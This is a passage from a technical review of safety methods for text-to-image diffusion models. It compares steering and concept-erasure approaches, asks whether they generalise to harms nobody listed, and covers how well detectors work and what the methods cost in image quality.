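
This is much like classifier-free guidance, except that it uses images instead of a prompt to push the prediction away from harm. Suppose the network predicts 0.5 for one number in the clean image, the unsafe images average 0.9 there, and $w$ is 0.2. Then $\beta^*$ is 0.25 and the corrected prediction is 0.5 + 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.9) = 0.4. If $x_t$ almost certainly came from a safe image, $w$ is close to 0 and the prediction barely changes.

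The formula is exact, but nobody can compute it for a real model, so Kim and colleagues approximate two parts of it. They estimate the unsafe average from $N$ stored images $x^{(n)}$, giving more weight to those that added noise could more easily have turned into $x_t$:

$$\hat E_{\text{unsafe}}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}x^{(n)}\,\frac{q(x_t\mid x^{(n)})}{\sum_{m}q(x_t\mid x^{(m)})}$$

Here $q$ is the probability of reaching $x_t$ by adding noise to a given image. The exact value of $\beta^*$ would require the same comparison with every safe image in the training data, which means billions of them at each step. They replace it with

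$$\beta^*\approx\eta\cdot\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}q(x_t\mid x^{(n)})$$

and choose the constant $\eta$ by hand. The push still grows as the image gets closer to the stored ones, but its size no longer follows from the theory.

*Training-Free Safe Denoisers* presents the exact formula as a guarantee of safety, but the approximation does not keep that guarantee. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts the method to text, assuming that safe data far outnumber unsafe data. Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) state in *The Tokens Strike Back* that this version offers no theoretical guarantee because it approximates $\beta^*$ in the same way. Two of these researchers also worked on the original method for images.

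The correction has to come early because a blend of stored pictures can push the overall composition away from harm, but acts as unwanted noise when the network is working on fine details. Kim and colleagues therefore apply it only between steps 1,000 and 780 of the noise schedule, which covers about eleven steps in a typical run of 50. Newer generators can finish an image in four steps or fewer, so the correction would apply to about one. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (Choi and Yoon, 2026) presents VESFlow, a method designed for such models that edits the velocity the network predicts and leaves the prompt unchanged.

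#### What the pile of images adds

For nudity, Kim and colleagues used 515 unsafe images. They tested the method on sets of adversarial prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, mostly combined with methods that use a list. The first three columns of figures are harmful rates in per cent.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 80.9 | 96.2 | 31.4 |
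| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1 | 62.9 | 88.1 | 29.3 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion with Safe Denoiser | 35.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 35.3 | 60.1 | 31.0 |
| SAFREE with Safe Denoiser | 12.7 | 20.7 | 46.9 | 30.7 |

On MMA-Diffusion, the Safe Denoiser alone reduced the rate from 96.2% to 63.3%, nearly as much as SAFREE did. Combining the two reduced it to 46.9%, so the images must catch some cases that the words miss. The MMA-Diffusion prompts avoid explicit terms, which explains why Safe Latent Diffusion does so badly on them and improves so much when the images are added.

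In another example, the prompt contains no harmful wording to catch. Asked for Barbie as the face of the world's most famous paintings, Stable Diffusion 1.4 imitated Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, though the prompt mentions neither Munch nor the painting. Given four versions of the painting as images to avoid, the model still drew Barbie but no longer imitated Munch's style.

The method is much less effective on a broad range of harms. Kim and colleagues used 3,000 images for this, tested with prompts from CoPro, and scored the results with the Q16 detector. The average score for inappropriate content fell from 0.223 to 0.187. When added to SAFREE, the method lowered the score only from 0.153 to 0.144, and the scores for illegal activity and shocking content got worse.

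The choice of images may partly explain this. Kim and colleagues picked the 3,000 "unsafe" images at random from pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had made from the I2P prompts. In tests by Schramowski and colleagues, only 39% of such pictures were inappropriate. If the same holds here, most of the 3,000 were harmless, and much of the steering was away from ordinary pictures. The 515 nude images, by contrast, had been filtered to keep only those with a NudeNet nudity score above 0.6.

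### What someone still has to supply

These methods need quite different things from the people who use them:

| Method | Names | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| CASteer | every concept to remove | prompt pairs, built from the name |
| RASteer | every concept to remove, and some to keep | prompt pairs, built from the names |
| ActAdd | none | a safe set and an unsafe set |
| CAT | none, but 23 subcategories guided the choice of examples | matched safe and unsafe prompts |
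| Safe Denoiser, used alone | none | unsafe images only |

Steering can therefore work without a list of names, but someone still has to decide what counts as harmful, and the examples reflect that decision. Gemini wrote CAT's pairs on request, one subcategory at a time. For the Safe Denoiser, NudeNet's criteria for nudity determined which images went into the smaller set, and the seven I2P categories shaped the larger one.

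The Safe Denoiser's protection depends closely on its stored examples. The strength of its push is proportional to the average of $q(x_t\mid x^{(n)})$, which shrinks quickly as the image being generated gets further from the stored ones. If the stored images were all nudes, a picture of a riot would get almost no correction. CAT has no such built-in limit when it runs without a gate, because its map shifts every activation, including those unlike anything in its training pairs. However, nothing in its training ensures that shifting those unfamiliar activations makes the output safe.

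## Does steering learned from examples cover harms that nobody listed?

*Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (Chrabąszcz et al., 2026) trains CAT on 23 subcategories of harm and tests it on new prompts from the same subcategories. A claim that such a method also covers other harms needs both a reason to expect that what it learned will carry over and an experiment that tests whether it does.

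### The argument for examples

The argument has three premises:

1. Different harms share features inside the model. A gunfight and a hate rally look quite different, but the network may represent both as threatening, for example.
2. A method that learns from varied examples can pick up these shared features, and will then act on any harm that has them.
3. A method that works from names can't act on a harm that has no name on its list.

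If all three are true, steering learned from examples should cover unlisted harms better than a list does.

The premise about names is the weakest. List-based methods turn names into vectors or noise predictions, which affect anything that overlaps with them. When Xiang and colleagues gave Safe Latent Diffusion only sexual terms, it still halved the rate of harmful outputs on violent prompts. If harms share features, the names on a list will carry those features too. Shared features therefore help both approaches, and the argument depends on whether examples isolate them better than names do.

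A simple model shows how much could carry over. Suppose every harm has a direction of length 1, made up of a part common to all harms and a part of its own at right angles to everything else. Let $q$ be the common part's share of the squared length. A method averages the directions of $n$ known harms and scales the result to length 1. Its push against a known harm and against a new one is then

$$\text{known}=\sqrt{q+\frac{1-q}{n}},\qquad \text{new}=\frac{q}{\sqrt{q+\frac{1-q}{n}}}$$

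| Common share, $q$ | Known harms, $n$ | Push against a known harm | Push against a new harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 0.04 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.41 | 0 |

Learning from a wider variety of harms helps, as the argument predicts. With a common share $q$ of 0.25, going from one known harm to six raises the push against a new harm from 0.25 to 0.41. But however many harms the method learns from, the push can't exceed $\sqrt q$, which is 0.5 here. The formulas are the same whether the directions come from names or from contrastive pairs. Real networks are more complicated, and only experiments can show how much different harms have in common in them.

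### What a fair test needs

A fair test leaves a whole category of harm out of everything that shapes the method, including the training examples and the prompts researchers use to set the strength, choose the layers or train a gate. Latent Guard's test on unseen concepts doesn't meet this standard, because all of those concepts were on the list it checked.

Every method in the comparison should also get information about the same categories. If a steering method is given examples from six categories, a list-based method should be given the names of those six, and neither should get any information about the seventh.

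Testing on one left-out category isn't enough, because some categories are much closer to the training data than others. Training on violence helps a method block shocking images, but probably doesn't help it block fake election photographs. Researchers also have to check that the pictures still show what the user asked for.

Finally, it helps to train the same method again with the category included. If $r_{\text{none}}$ is the harmful rate without protection, and $r_{\text{out}}$ and $r_{\text{in}}$ are the rates with the category left out and included, then

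$$\text{transfer}=\frac{r_{\text{none}}-r_{\text{out}}}{r_{\text{none}}-r_{\text{in}}}$$

gives the share of the protection that carries over. If the rates are 20%, 12% and 10%, transfer is 0.8. Without $r_{\text{in}}$, a poor result is ambiguous, since the method may fail to generalise or may simply not work very well on anything.

### How SafeDIG works

SafeDIG (Xue et al., May 2026) comes fairly close to testing whether steering learned from examples covers harms that nobody listed. It learns from six of the seven I2P categories and then adapts to the seventh, sexual content, with a small amount of data.

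The method relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites activations as a few active features. An encoder $E$ turns an activation $a$ into a much longer list of numbers, $z$, and a decoder $D$ turns $z$ back into an approximation of the activation, $\hat a$. Training minimises

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,\qquad z=E(a),\quad \hat a=D(z)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. In SafeDIG, $z$ has 16 times as many entries as $a$, but only a few should be active at once. Ideally, each active entry stands for something recognisable, such as blood or bare skin, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

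SafeDIG trains the autoencoder on differences between activations. For each harmful prompt, the researchers write a safe version with the same subject, style and composition, then subtract the harmful prompt's activation from the safe one's. To adapt to a new category, they freeze the encoder and retrain the decoder on 64 or 256 samples from that category, mixed with some of the old data. This assumes that the features of harm stay the same across categories and only their form inside the network changes, which is a version of the premise that harms share features.

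During generation, SafeDIG uses one of two operations:

$$\text{Blend: } a'=(1-\beta)\,a+\beta\,\hat a\qquad\quad \text{Repel: } a'=a-\gamma\,(\hat a_{\text{harm}}-a)$$

Blend moves the activation towards its reconstruction. Repel moves the activation away from $\hat a_{\text{harm}}$, a reconstruction that uses only the features linked to harm. The encoder's input during generation differs slightly from its training input. It learned from differences between two activations, but a user supplies only one prompt, so during generation the encoder receives the activation itself.

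#### Choosing where to steer

Xue and colleagues compare steering in the text encoder, the double-stream blocks, and the single-stream blocks of FLUX.1 Dev. The double-stream blocks are in the middle of the model and keep separate weights for text and image. The single-stream blocks are nearer the output, use the same weights for both, and form the details of the picture.

Before training any autoencoder, a program called the router scores each combination of place and operation:

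$$R=\alpha S_{\text{sem}}+\rho S_{\text{bind}}+\eta S_{\text{stab}}-\xi C$$

- $S_{\text{sem}}$ measures how well the safe-minus-harmful differences match the name of the harm category.
- $S_{\text{bind}}$ measures how well they match the image tokens.
- $S_{\text{stab}}$ is higher if the steering changes activations by similar amounts across prompts and steps.
- $C$ is the cost in size, time and strength.
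- $\alpha$, $\rho$, $\eta$ and $\xi$ are weights that add up to 1.

The router uses data from the target category and the other six. It also uses the categories' names, so the method still includes a short list of categories even though it learns from examples.

### SafeDIG with and without examples of the target harm

In the main result on FLUX.1 Dev, SafeDIG lowered the harmful rate for sexual prompts from 44.56% to 30.29% per prompt, and 16.49% to 7.98% per image. But the versions that had seen no sexual examples did much worse. The table combines Xue and colleagues' main results with their ablations, and adds what each method was given.

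| Method | Data on harm | Sexual prompts: rate per prompt (%) | Rate per image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.56 | 16.49 |
| SAFREE | keywords for the other six categories | 51.87 | 20.47 |
| ESD | prompts from the other six | 49.22 | 15.36 |
| EraseDiff | prompts from the other six | 42.44 | 15.86 |
| Autoencoder, text encoder | pairs from the other six | 50.11 | 13.93 |
| Autoencoder, double-stream | pairs from the other six | 51.22 | 16.17 |
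| Autoencoder, single-stream | pairs from the other six | 51.00 | 15.88 |
| Adapted, text encoder | the same, plus sexual samples | 44.67 | 12.94 |
| Adapted, double-stream | the same, plus sexual samples | 43.44 | 11.79 |
| Adapted, single-stream | the same, plus sexual samples | 46.78 | 14.69 |
| Full SafeDIG | the same, plus the router | 30.29 | 7.98 |

Without sexual examples, all three versions of SafeDIG did worse than an unprotected model when measured per prompt, and only slightly to moderately better when measured per image. SafeDIG's large lead disappeared, and it did about as well as rivals given the same six categories. In that group, EraseDiff, an erasure method, had the lowest rate per prompt, and steering the text encoder had the lowest rate per image.

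The two rates moved in opposite directions because the unsafe images were spread across more prompts. Without protection, prompts that produced any unsafe images produced an average of 3.7 out of ten. With the text-encoder version, more prompts produced an unsafe image, but the average fell to 2.8. False alarms could account for much of the increase in the rate per prompt, which rose by 5.5 to 6.7 points. If steering changed the pictures enough to raise the detectors' false-alarm rate by one percentage point, about 10% of the clean prompts would get at least one false alarm in ten images, which would add about five points to the rate per prompt.

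The full system's score of 30.29% is also hard to explain, because the router chooses among the places to steer and the best fixed place scored much higher, at 43.44%. The choice between Blend and Repel may explain some of the gap. But when Xue and colleagues tested the router without the adapted autoencoder, it scored 42.11% per prompt and 11.97% per image. Choosing where to steer can't make images safer by itself. An appendix describes a component that compares each prompt with a "safety concept set" and then allows it, cleans it up or drops it, much as Latent Guard checks prompts against its list. The description of the main experiments doesn't mention this component, but if it was running, part of SafeDIG's protection came from a list.

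The test may also overstate how well the adapted versions perform. Their sexual samples came from I2P, and the evaluation covers all 4,703 I2P prompts, so it probably includes some prompts they had adapted to.

#### The rivals did better on Stable Diffusion 3.5

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, SAFREE and ESD, two of the methods compared with SafeDIG, reduced sexual content considerably without keywords or training prompts about it. The unprotected model's rates were 68.00% per prompt and 29.63% per image. SAFREE lowered them to 52.34% and 22.28% using keywords for the other six categories, and ESD lowered them to 48.44% and 19.91% after training on prompts from those categories. SafeDIG lowered them further, to 44.71% and 16.23%, but it was given sexual examples to adapt to.

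ESD therefore achieved more than four-fifths of SafeDIG's reduction per prompt without them. SAFREE's result contradicts the premise that a method based on names can't affect what isn't named. But the effect depends heavily on the model, since the same keywords made things worse on FLUX.1 Dev. Xue and colleagues give no results for unadapted SafeDIG on Stable Diffusion 3.5, so we can't tell whether its examples would have carried over better than SAFREE's keywords.

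### Leaving a category out and putting it back

Xue and colleagues repeated the FLUX.1 experiment with violence as the left-out category. One set of autoencoders learned from everything except sexual content, and the other from everything except violence. Each of these two categories therefore has one result with it left out and one with it included, and comparing the two gives an estimate of transfer. The figures are harmful rates per image, before any adaptation.

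| Where the method steers | Sexual: left out (%) | Sexual: included (%) | Violence: left out (%) | Violence: included (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 16.49 | 16.49 | 23.65 | 23.65 |
| Text encoder | 13.93 | 13.59 | 18.90 | 17.78 |
| Double-stream blocks | 16.17 | 11.56 | 18.36 | 23.61 |
| Single-stream blocks | 15.88 | 14.04 | 21.90 | 18.78 |

In the text encoder, most of the protection carried over, with transfer of 0.88 for sexual content and 0.81 for violence. This is the best support in these experiments for the premise that harms share features. But the protection was small, and even with violence included, the rate fell only from 23.65% to 17.78%.

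The double-stream results make no sense as a measure of generalisation, because including violence in the training made the method much worse at suppressing it. The two double-stream autoencoders differed just as widely across all seven categories together, at 24.25% and 19.17%, so chance differences between training runs may be as large as the effects being measured. Each autoencoder was trained on at most 900 samples, and the paper reports one result per setting.

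When the training included sexual content, the three versions had per-prompt rates between 43.67% and 45.78%, about the same as with no protection. When it included violence, the rates ranged from 51.40% to 59.38%, compared with 51.96% without steering. By this measure, the basic method hardly worked even on categories included in its training, so its failure on other categories is weak evidence that steering in general can't transfer to them.

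Examples of the target harm don't always help either. Adapting the double-stream version to violence lowered its per-image violence rate only from 18.36% to 17.90%. Adapting the single-stream version raised the rate from 21.90% to 29.59%, well above that of the unprotected model.

### Other tests with unseen categories

In *PromptSafe*, Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable result for learning from examples. Their method adds learned vectors to the start of the encoded prompt, where they act like extra words but don't correspond to any real ones. They collected harmful prompts in four categories (sexual, violent, political and disturbing) and had GPT-4o rewrite each as a safe prompt with a similar meaning. After filtering, 572 pairs remained.

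Training compares three noise predictions, for the harmful prompt ($\epsilon^m$), for the safe rewrite ($\epsilon^s$), and for the harmful prompt with the learned vector in front ($\tilde\epsilon^m$):

$$\mathcal L=\max\big(0,\;\lVert\tilde\epsilon^m-\epsilon^s\rVert^2-\lVert\tilde\epsilon^m-\epsilon^m\rVert^2+M\big)$$

The loss reaches zero once the prediction with the vector is closer to the safe prediction than to the harmful one by a margin $M$. Another term keeps the vector from changing predictions for safe prompts. During generation, a gate estimates how harmful the prompt is and scales the vectors accordingly.

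Jing and colleagues tested PromptSafe with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the five I2P categories they had left out: self-harm, shocking content, hate, illegal activity and harassment. The harmful rate fell from 14.5% to 2.0%. With PromptGuard, an earlier method of the same type that learns from pairs of images, it fell to 4.5%. PromptSafe's 86% reduction is close to the 94% it achieved on its own four categories, so nearly all of the effect seems to carry over.

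"Disturbing" and "shocking" mean nearly the same thing, so at least one of the five categories wasn't really new. The percentages fit a test of 200 images. If that was the test size, PromptGuard left nine unsafe images and PromptSafe left four, a difference that could be chance. The fall from 29 unsafe images to four is too large to be chance.

The gate might also respond to style. It learned to tell harmful prompts from the plain captions of an ordinary photo collection, and I2P prompts often read differently from those captions. With the gate always fully open, PromptSafe's CLIP score on ordinary prompts dropped to 22.55, so the vectors change pictures a great deal wherever they apply. If the gate opened wide for any prompt that doesn't sound like a photo caption, the vectors would cover many unlisted harms but also alter harmless artistic prompts. Jing and colleagues found little damage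 on their two collections of harmless prompts, where the CLIP score fell by at most 0.65, but they don't report how well the pictures for the five unseen categories kept the rest of the prompt.

The test on unseen categories did not include any list-based methods. The result therefore shows that steering learned from examples can work on categories outside its training data, but not that it covers more than a list would.

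#### Near neighbours and new wordings

*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) describes a related experiment with a permanent edit to models that build an image from a fixed collection of visual building blocks, called the codebook, rather than by removing noise. The researchers compared the model's representations of safe and harmful prompts about violence, found the main directions that separated them, and removed those directions from the codebook.

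They then tested prompts about blood, weapons, brutality and cruelty. The harmful rate fell from 48% to 35% overall, and by 10 to 14 percentage points in each of the four groups, about as much as for violence itself. Most people would count all four as violence, though the researchers describe them as unseen types of harm. The result shows that an edit can also reduce harms similar to its examples, and that steering isn't the only method that can do this.

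A method that learns from examples can work less well when prompts are worded differently, even if the harm is the same. In *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026) use labelled examples to learn which attention patterns accompany unsafe images, then shift the model's attention away from those patterns as it generates. They tested this on a version of FLUX.1 Dev that someone had retrained to produce explicit images. The share of images with nudity fell from 56.3% to 39.6% on I2P prompts, but only from 81.5% to 70.5% on SneakyPrompts, a set of disguised prompts. The relative reduction on SneakyPrompts was less than half as large. Azam and colleagues acknowledge that what the method has learned can limit the unsafe content it covers, and hope that better training would help.

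### Examples come sorted into categories

Most sets of examples begin as lists, as CAT's did, which weakens the argument's contrast between the two. PromptSafe trains a separate vector for each of its four categories and puts all four vectors in front of every prompt. SafeDIG used the category label to find the harmful phrase in each prompt before rewriting it.

A list of examples can be more useful than a list of names, because the examples show what a name covers. But it also misses any harm that its writers overlooked.

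*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, November 2026) explicitly relies on this structure, giving each harm a pack of examples divided into families. The pack for violence has families for blood, weapons, fighting and distress. Each family contains harmful phrases, pictures, and safe phrases to replace the harmful ones, such as "handshake" for "knife attack".

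At each step, the program compares the direction of the user's prompt with that of the harm as a whole. Once they are similar enough, it works out which parts of the image match which family, and corrects each part separately:

$$\tilde\epsilon_{\text{safe}}=\tilde\epsilon+s\sum_f M_f\odot\big(d_f^{\,\text{safe}}-d_f^{\,\text{harm}}\big)$$

Here $\tilde\epsilon$ is the ordinary guided prediction, $M_f$ marks where family $f$ appears, the two $d$s are the directions for the family's safe and harmful phrases, and $s$ is the strength. Steering can turn a knife in one corner of an image into a handshake while removing the blood in another.

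Kil and colleagues tested whether the finer divisions matter by averaging all the families of a harm into one. They used 60 prompts from each I2P category and counted images that a judge rated safe or only partly unsafe. Averaging lowered this share from 73.6% to 67.6%. The share fell most for self-harm (11.6 points) and illegal activity (10.0 points), and did not fall for sexual content. Averaging should have made little difference if harms consisted mainly of shared features, so the overall drop fits the view that much of each harm is specific to it.

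In the same experiments, however, switching on the packs for all seven categories at once raised the share of acceptable images for illegal activity from 46.7% to 65.0% (from 28 images to 39). Packs for other harms evidently caught some images that the pack for illegal activity had missed. The share of acceptable images for sexual content fell from 98.3% to 88.3%, and the average across categories hardly changed, at 73.1%. Real harms therefore do overlap, but unevenly, and the packs that helped were still organised by named categories of harm.

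These experiments don't test unlisted harms, because every category had its own pack. Each category also had its own settings in the main experiments, with a strength of 7.5 for self-harm and 30 for harassment. An operator couldn't tune the method this way for a harm that nobody had thought of.

### A detector also has a list

An unlisted harm is a problem for measurement as well as for protection, because a detector counts only what it can recognise. Jing and colleagues measured the PromptSafe result with a detector from the Unsafe Diffusion project, apparently the same MultiHeaded detector that caught few harmful combinations in TwoHamsters before extra training. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists no score for this detector on self-harm or illegal activity, two of the five categories that PromptSafe had to generalise to, and a score of only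 29.2 out of 100 on hate. The detector may therefore have missed unsafe images in these categories both before and after steering.

Xue and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with Q16 and NudeNet. They ran unprotected models on MM-SafetyBench, which has 1,680 harmful prompts in 14 categories. The detectors flagged 32.58% of FLUX.1 Dev's images in the hate speech category, but only 4.43% in financial advice and 2.85% in legal opinions. The researchers warn that these rates may be low because the detectors miss harmful images, not because the model is safe.

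They also conclude, more hopefully, that harmful images may share general visual cues, because the detectors flag some images in categories they were never designed for, such as policy and finance. False alarms seem just as likely an explanation. For another model, PixArt, the detectors flagged 52.20% of images generated from prompts about health advice, and ordinary medical pictures of wounds or operations could easily set off Q16.

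Detectors can give very different results, even for nudity. When Azam and colleagues checked their unprotected model's I2P images, NudeNet found exposed body parts in 56.3% of them, while the vision-language model Qwen-VL classified 8.1% as unsafe. In the codebook experiments, the detectors matched human judgments on 71% of images for sexual content and 68% for violence. A model that both generates and interprets images matched them on 83% and 91%.

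Safety classifiers can also count ruined pictures as safe. Kil and colleagues found that NudeNet and Q16 often do this with meaningless noise, so they had their judge use a separate label for pictures that no longer showed the subject. On one set of adversarial nudity prompts, the erasure method RECE left no fully explicit images, but 45.6% of its pictures contained no recognisable person. The judge agreed with human ratings 93.0% of the time for sexual content and 70.0% for harassment, which had the lowest agreement and is the hardest kind of harm to define.

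#### Judges and their policies

More capable judges still have this problem if they learn from a single set of rules. Piao and colleagues built SafeEditBench to test this. They took unsafe images and had an image editor change only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled 62 pairs of original and edited images under five policies. None of the images counted as unsafe under the most permissive policy, while 59% did under the strictest, which forbids even a kiss.

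Judges trained on one policy did well on it but much worse on the others, and some lost their general ability to follow instructions. The effects of safety training can also be uneven across types of harm. On a separate benchmark, UnsafeBench, the safety-trained judge QwenGuard scored 74.2 on shocking images, compared with 47.2 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5. But QwenGuard scored lower than Qwen2.5 on political content (12.2 against 23.3) and spam (3.7 against 23.0).

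Piao and colleagues first taught a model to describe harmful images in detail, without labelling them safe or unsafe. This alone brought its overall score to 67.0, compared with 43.6 for QwenGuard. They then trained the model to apply whatever written policy it was given, and the score rose to 72.2. Broad knowledge of what harmful images contain seems to transfer better than training on safe or unsafe labels. This gives some support to the idea that varied examples can teach something general, but someone still has to write the policy.

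Shared features also can't determine whether an image is allowed when the five policies disagree about it, because the picture is the same and only the rule differs. Most of the policies allow an embrace, but the strictest forbids it. One allows sexually suggestive images, while others don't. Steering learned from gunfights might extend to riots if the network represents them similarly, but a rule against kissing can't be inferred from examples of gore.

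Even a well-designed test can hide a category of harm only from the safety method, because somebody has to tell the judge what to look for. The test therefore covers only harms that are already on someone's list. The only way to check for other harms is for people to look through the pictures and notice that something is wrong.

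## What do these methods cost, and can they be combined?

Every safety method changes some acceptable images, and most also take extra computing time. Developers have to weigh these drawbacks when choosing between erasure and steering. They might hope to get more protection by combining both methods.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Erasing "cat" from a model should not affect its ability to draw tigers. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built EraseBench, a benchmark that tests for such side effects. It groups more than 100 concepts by how they are related. Some look alike (cats and tigers), some are artists with similar styles, some belong to the same family (goldfish and koi), and some are usually paired (sun and moon). The researchers erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion and then generated images of related concepts, with more than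 ten prompts per concept and ten images per prompt. They used CLIP to check whether each image matched its prompt.

The table gives the percentage of images that CLIP recognised. The first two columns should be low after erasure and the other three should stay high. Receler is an erasure method that trains against adversarial prompts.

| Method | Erased object | Its synonyms | Objects that look similar | Artists with a similar style | Other half of a pair |
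|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

UCE does the least damage but also erases the least. Receler erases the most, but it leaves only a third of similar artists recognisable, and recognition of other concepts in the same family as the erased one fell from 92.1% to 36.7%. Stronger erasure doesn't always do more damage, though. ESD, MACE, AdvUnlearn and Receler differ a lot in how well they remove an object, yet recognition of similar-looking objects is about 65% with all four.

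Erasure can lower the quality of pictures even when their subjects remain recognisable. After UCE erased "cat", a model trained on human ratings scored pictures of related animals at 72.4 for freedom from distortions, down from 87.7. Eleven people from the researchers' institution also preferred images made before erasure to those made after it.

Listing related concepts to protect helps only partly. When Amara and colleagues added tigers, panthers and similar animals to the list, images of those animals improved, but the erased concept, cat, gradually returned. The worked example for UCE showed the same conflict in two dimensions. Erasing a concept together with its synonyms worked better and raised the average distortion score from 71.9 to 78.3, while adding unrelated targets left it at 71.4.

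EraseBench may make methods that use an anchor look somewhat worse than they are, because it redirected every target to the empty prompt, and a distant anchor tends to do more damage than a close one. It also tried closer anchors in two cases, "Post-Impressionism" for Van Gogh and "Internet meme" for Grumpy Cat, but found no consistent improvement.

### What the usual quality scores miss

Most papers measure damage with FID and the CLIP score on everyday captions. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores make safe models look better than they are. For example, an image of two red vases can get a good CLIP score even when the prompt asked for three blue ones.

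TIFA, a stricter test, turns each prompt into questions about the picture, such as how many vases there are and what colour they are. It has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, which a vision-language model answers from the generated images. The table shows the results for methods that suppress nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The harmful rate is an average over four sets of adversarial prompts and the sexual prompts in I2P. The last column comes from a second test, GenEval, and gives the percentage of images that correctly show two requested objects.

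| Method | Harmful rate (%) | FID | CLIP score | TIFA | Two objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 17.2 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 34.9 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 59.8 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 25.8 |
| RECE | 18.1 | 17.5 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 27.5 |
| DES | 1.0 | 16.2 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 30.1 |
| STEREO | 2.5 | 21.7 | 24.6 | 69.9 | 17.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4 | 20.7 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 20.5 |
| MACE | 7.4 | 24.9 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 8.8 |

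The drawbacks are clearest with DES, which retrains the text encoder to move unsafe prompts towards a distant safe one. The edited model has a better FID than the unedited one, but its images match fewer of the details in a prompt, and its TIFA score on prompts about food fell by 13 points. A model edited with MACE can still draw single objects fairly well, but it draws two together only a quarter as often as it did before editing.

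"Illusion" is a fair word for the impression FID gives here, but it seems too strong for the CLIP score, which ranks the methods in the same order as TIFA except for a tie between DES and Safe Latent Diffusion. The bigger problems with the CLIP score are that a one-point drop looks negligible and that an average over all prompts hides a collapse in one subject.

TIFA results also vary between papers. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, report a TIFA score of 79.9 for AdvUnlearn and 81.3 for the unedited model, a loss of 2%. Yousaf and colleagues found a loss of 17%. The two papers roughly agree that MACE causes a large loss.

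Mansi and colleagues' comparison also puts steering and erasure side by side. Safe Latent Diffusion scores 78.2, 76.6 and 72.0 at its medium, strong and maximum settings, and SAFREE scores 79.0. Among the erasure methods, UCE and ESD score 80.5 and MACE scores 71.1. Several of the safety figures printed alongside these scores exactly match those in SAFREE's own paper, so the comparison probably doesn't come from a single new test. Neither approach is clearly less damaging, and both do damage at strong settings.

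#### Why counts and colours suffer

Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to the text encoder, which many of these methods retrain. They measure how widely the encodings of harmless prompts are spread:

$$S=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the encoding of prompt $i$, scaled to length 1, $\bar z$ is the average, and $B$ is the number of prompts. Safety training shrinks this spread to 80% of its original value with DES and to about 72% with AdvUnlearn. It also changes which prompts are neighbours, so "three golden retrievers" may end up closer to a prompt about cats than before. Within DES, the subjects whose spread shrank most had the largest drops in TIFA score, with a correlation of −0.86. The shrinking could plausibly cause the errors, though the correlation doesn't prove it. If "two dogs" and "three dogs" have nearly the same encoding, the image network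 has little information to distinguish them.

Their remedy adds two terms to DES's training. One is $\max(0,\,S_0-S_\theta)$, which penalises the new encoder if its spread $S_\theta$ falls below the original spread $S_0$. The other preserves each harmless prompt's similarities to its 15 nearest neighbours. They call the method SAGE, but it is unrelated to the SAGE that Zhu and colleagues built to search for other wordings. It raised TIFA from 71.6 to 75.4, close to the original 76.3, with a harmful rate of 1.2%.

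Keeping the old neighbourhoods can bring nudity back, because some harmless prompts sit close to it in the original encoder. Yousaf and colleagues therefore shift the encodings in the direction of "nudity" before comparing them. In a smaller test, omitting this shift raised the harmful rate from 1.1% to 4.3%. The number of neighbours mattered about as much, with rates ranging from 1.1% to 4.1% in no clear pattern. They chose 15 neighbours using prompts from the same sets as the final results, so the 1.2% rate may be slightly too low.

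#### Extending the method to other harms

The nudity-only version of SAGE was trained on 6,911 pairs of unsafe and safe prompts. Yousaf and colleagues added 8,931 more pairs to cover violence and illegal activity as well. On the six non-sexual categories of I2P, the average harmful rate fell from 30.1% to 1.4%. But the CLIP score on ordinary prompts also fell, from 26.4 for the nudity-only version to 24.9, a large drop for a method designed to preserve image quality.

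As with the edited codebook, the benefit extended without any steering to neighbouring categories that the added pairs didn't cover. The pairs came from the violence and illegal activity categories, but the rate for hate fell from 20.4% to zero and the rate for harassment from 21.5% to 1.9%. DES, with the same kind of added data, did nearly as well. However, the drop in the CLIP score suggests that those pictures may have lost some of what their prompts described.

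### Removing only what is specific to the target

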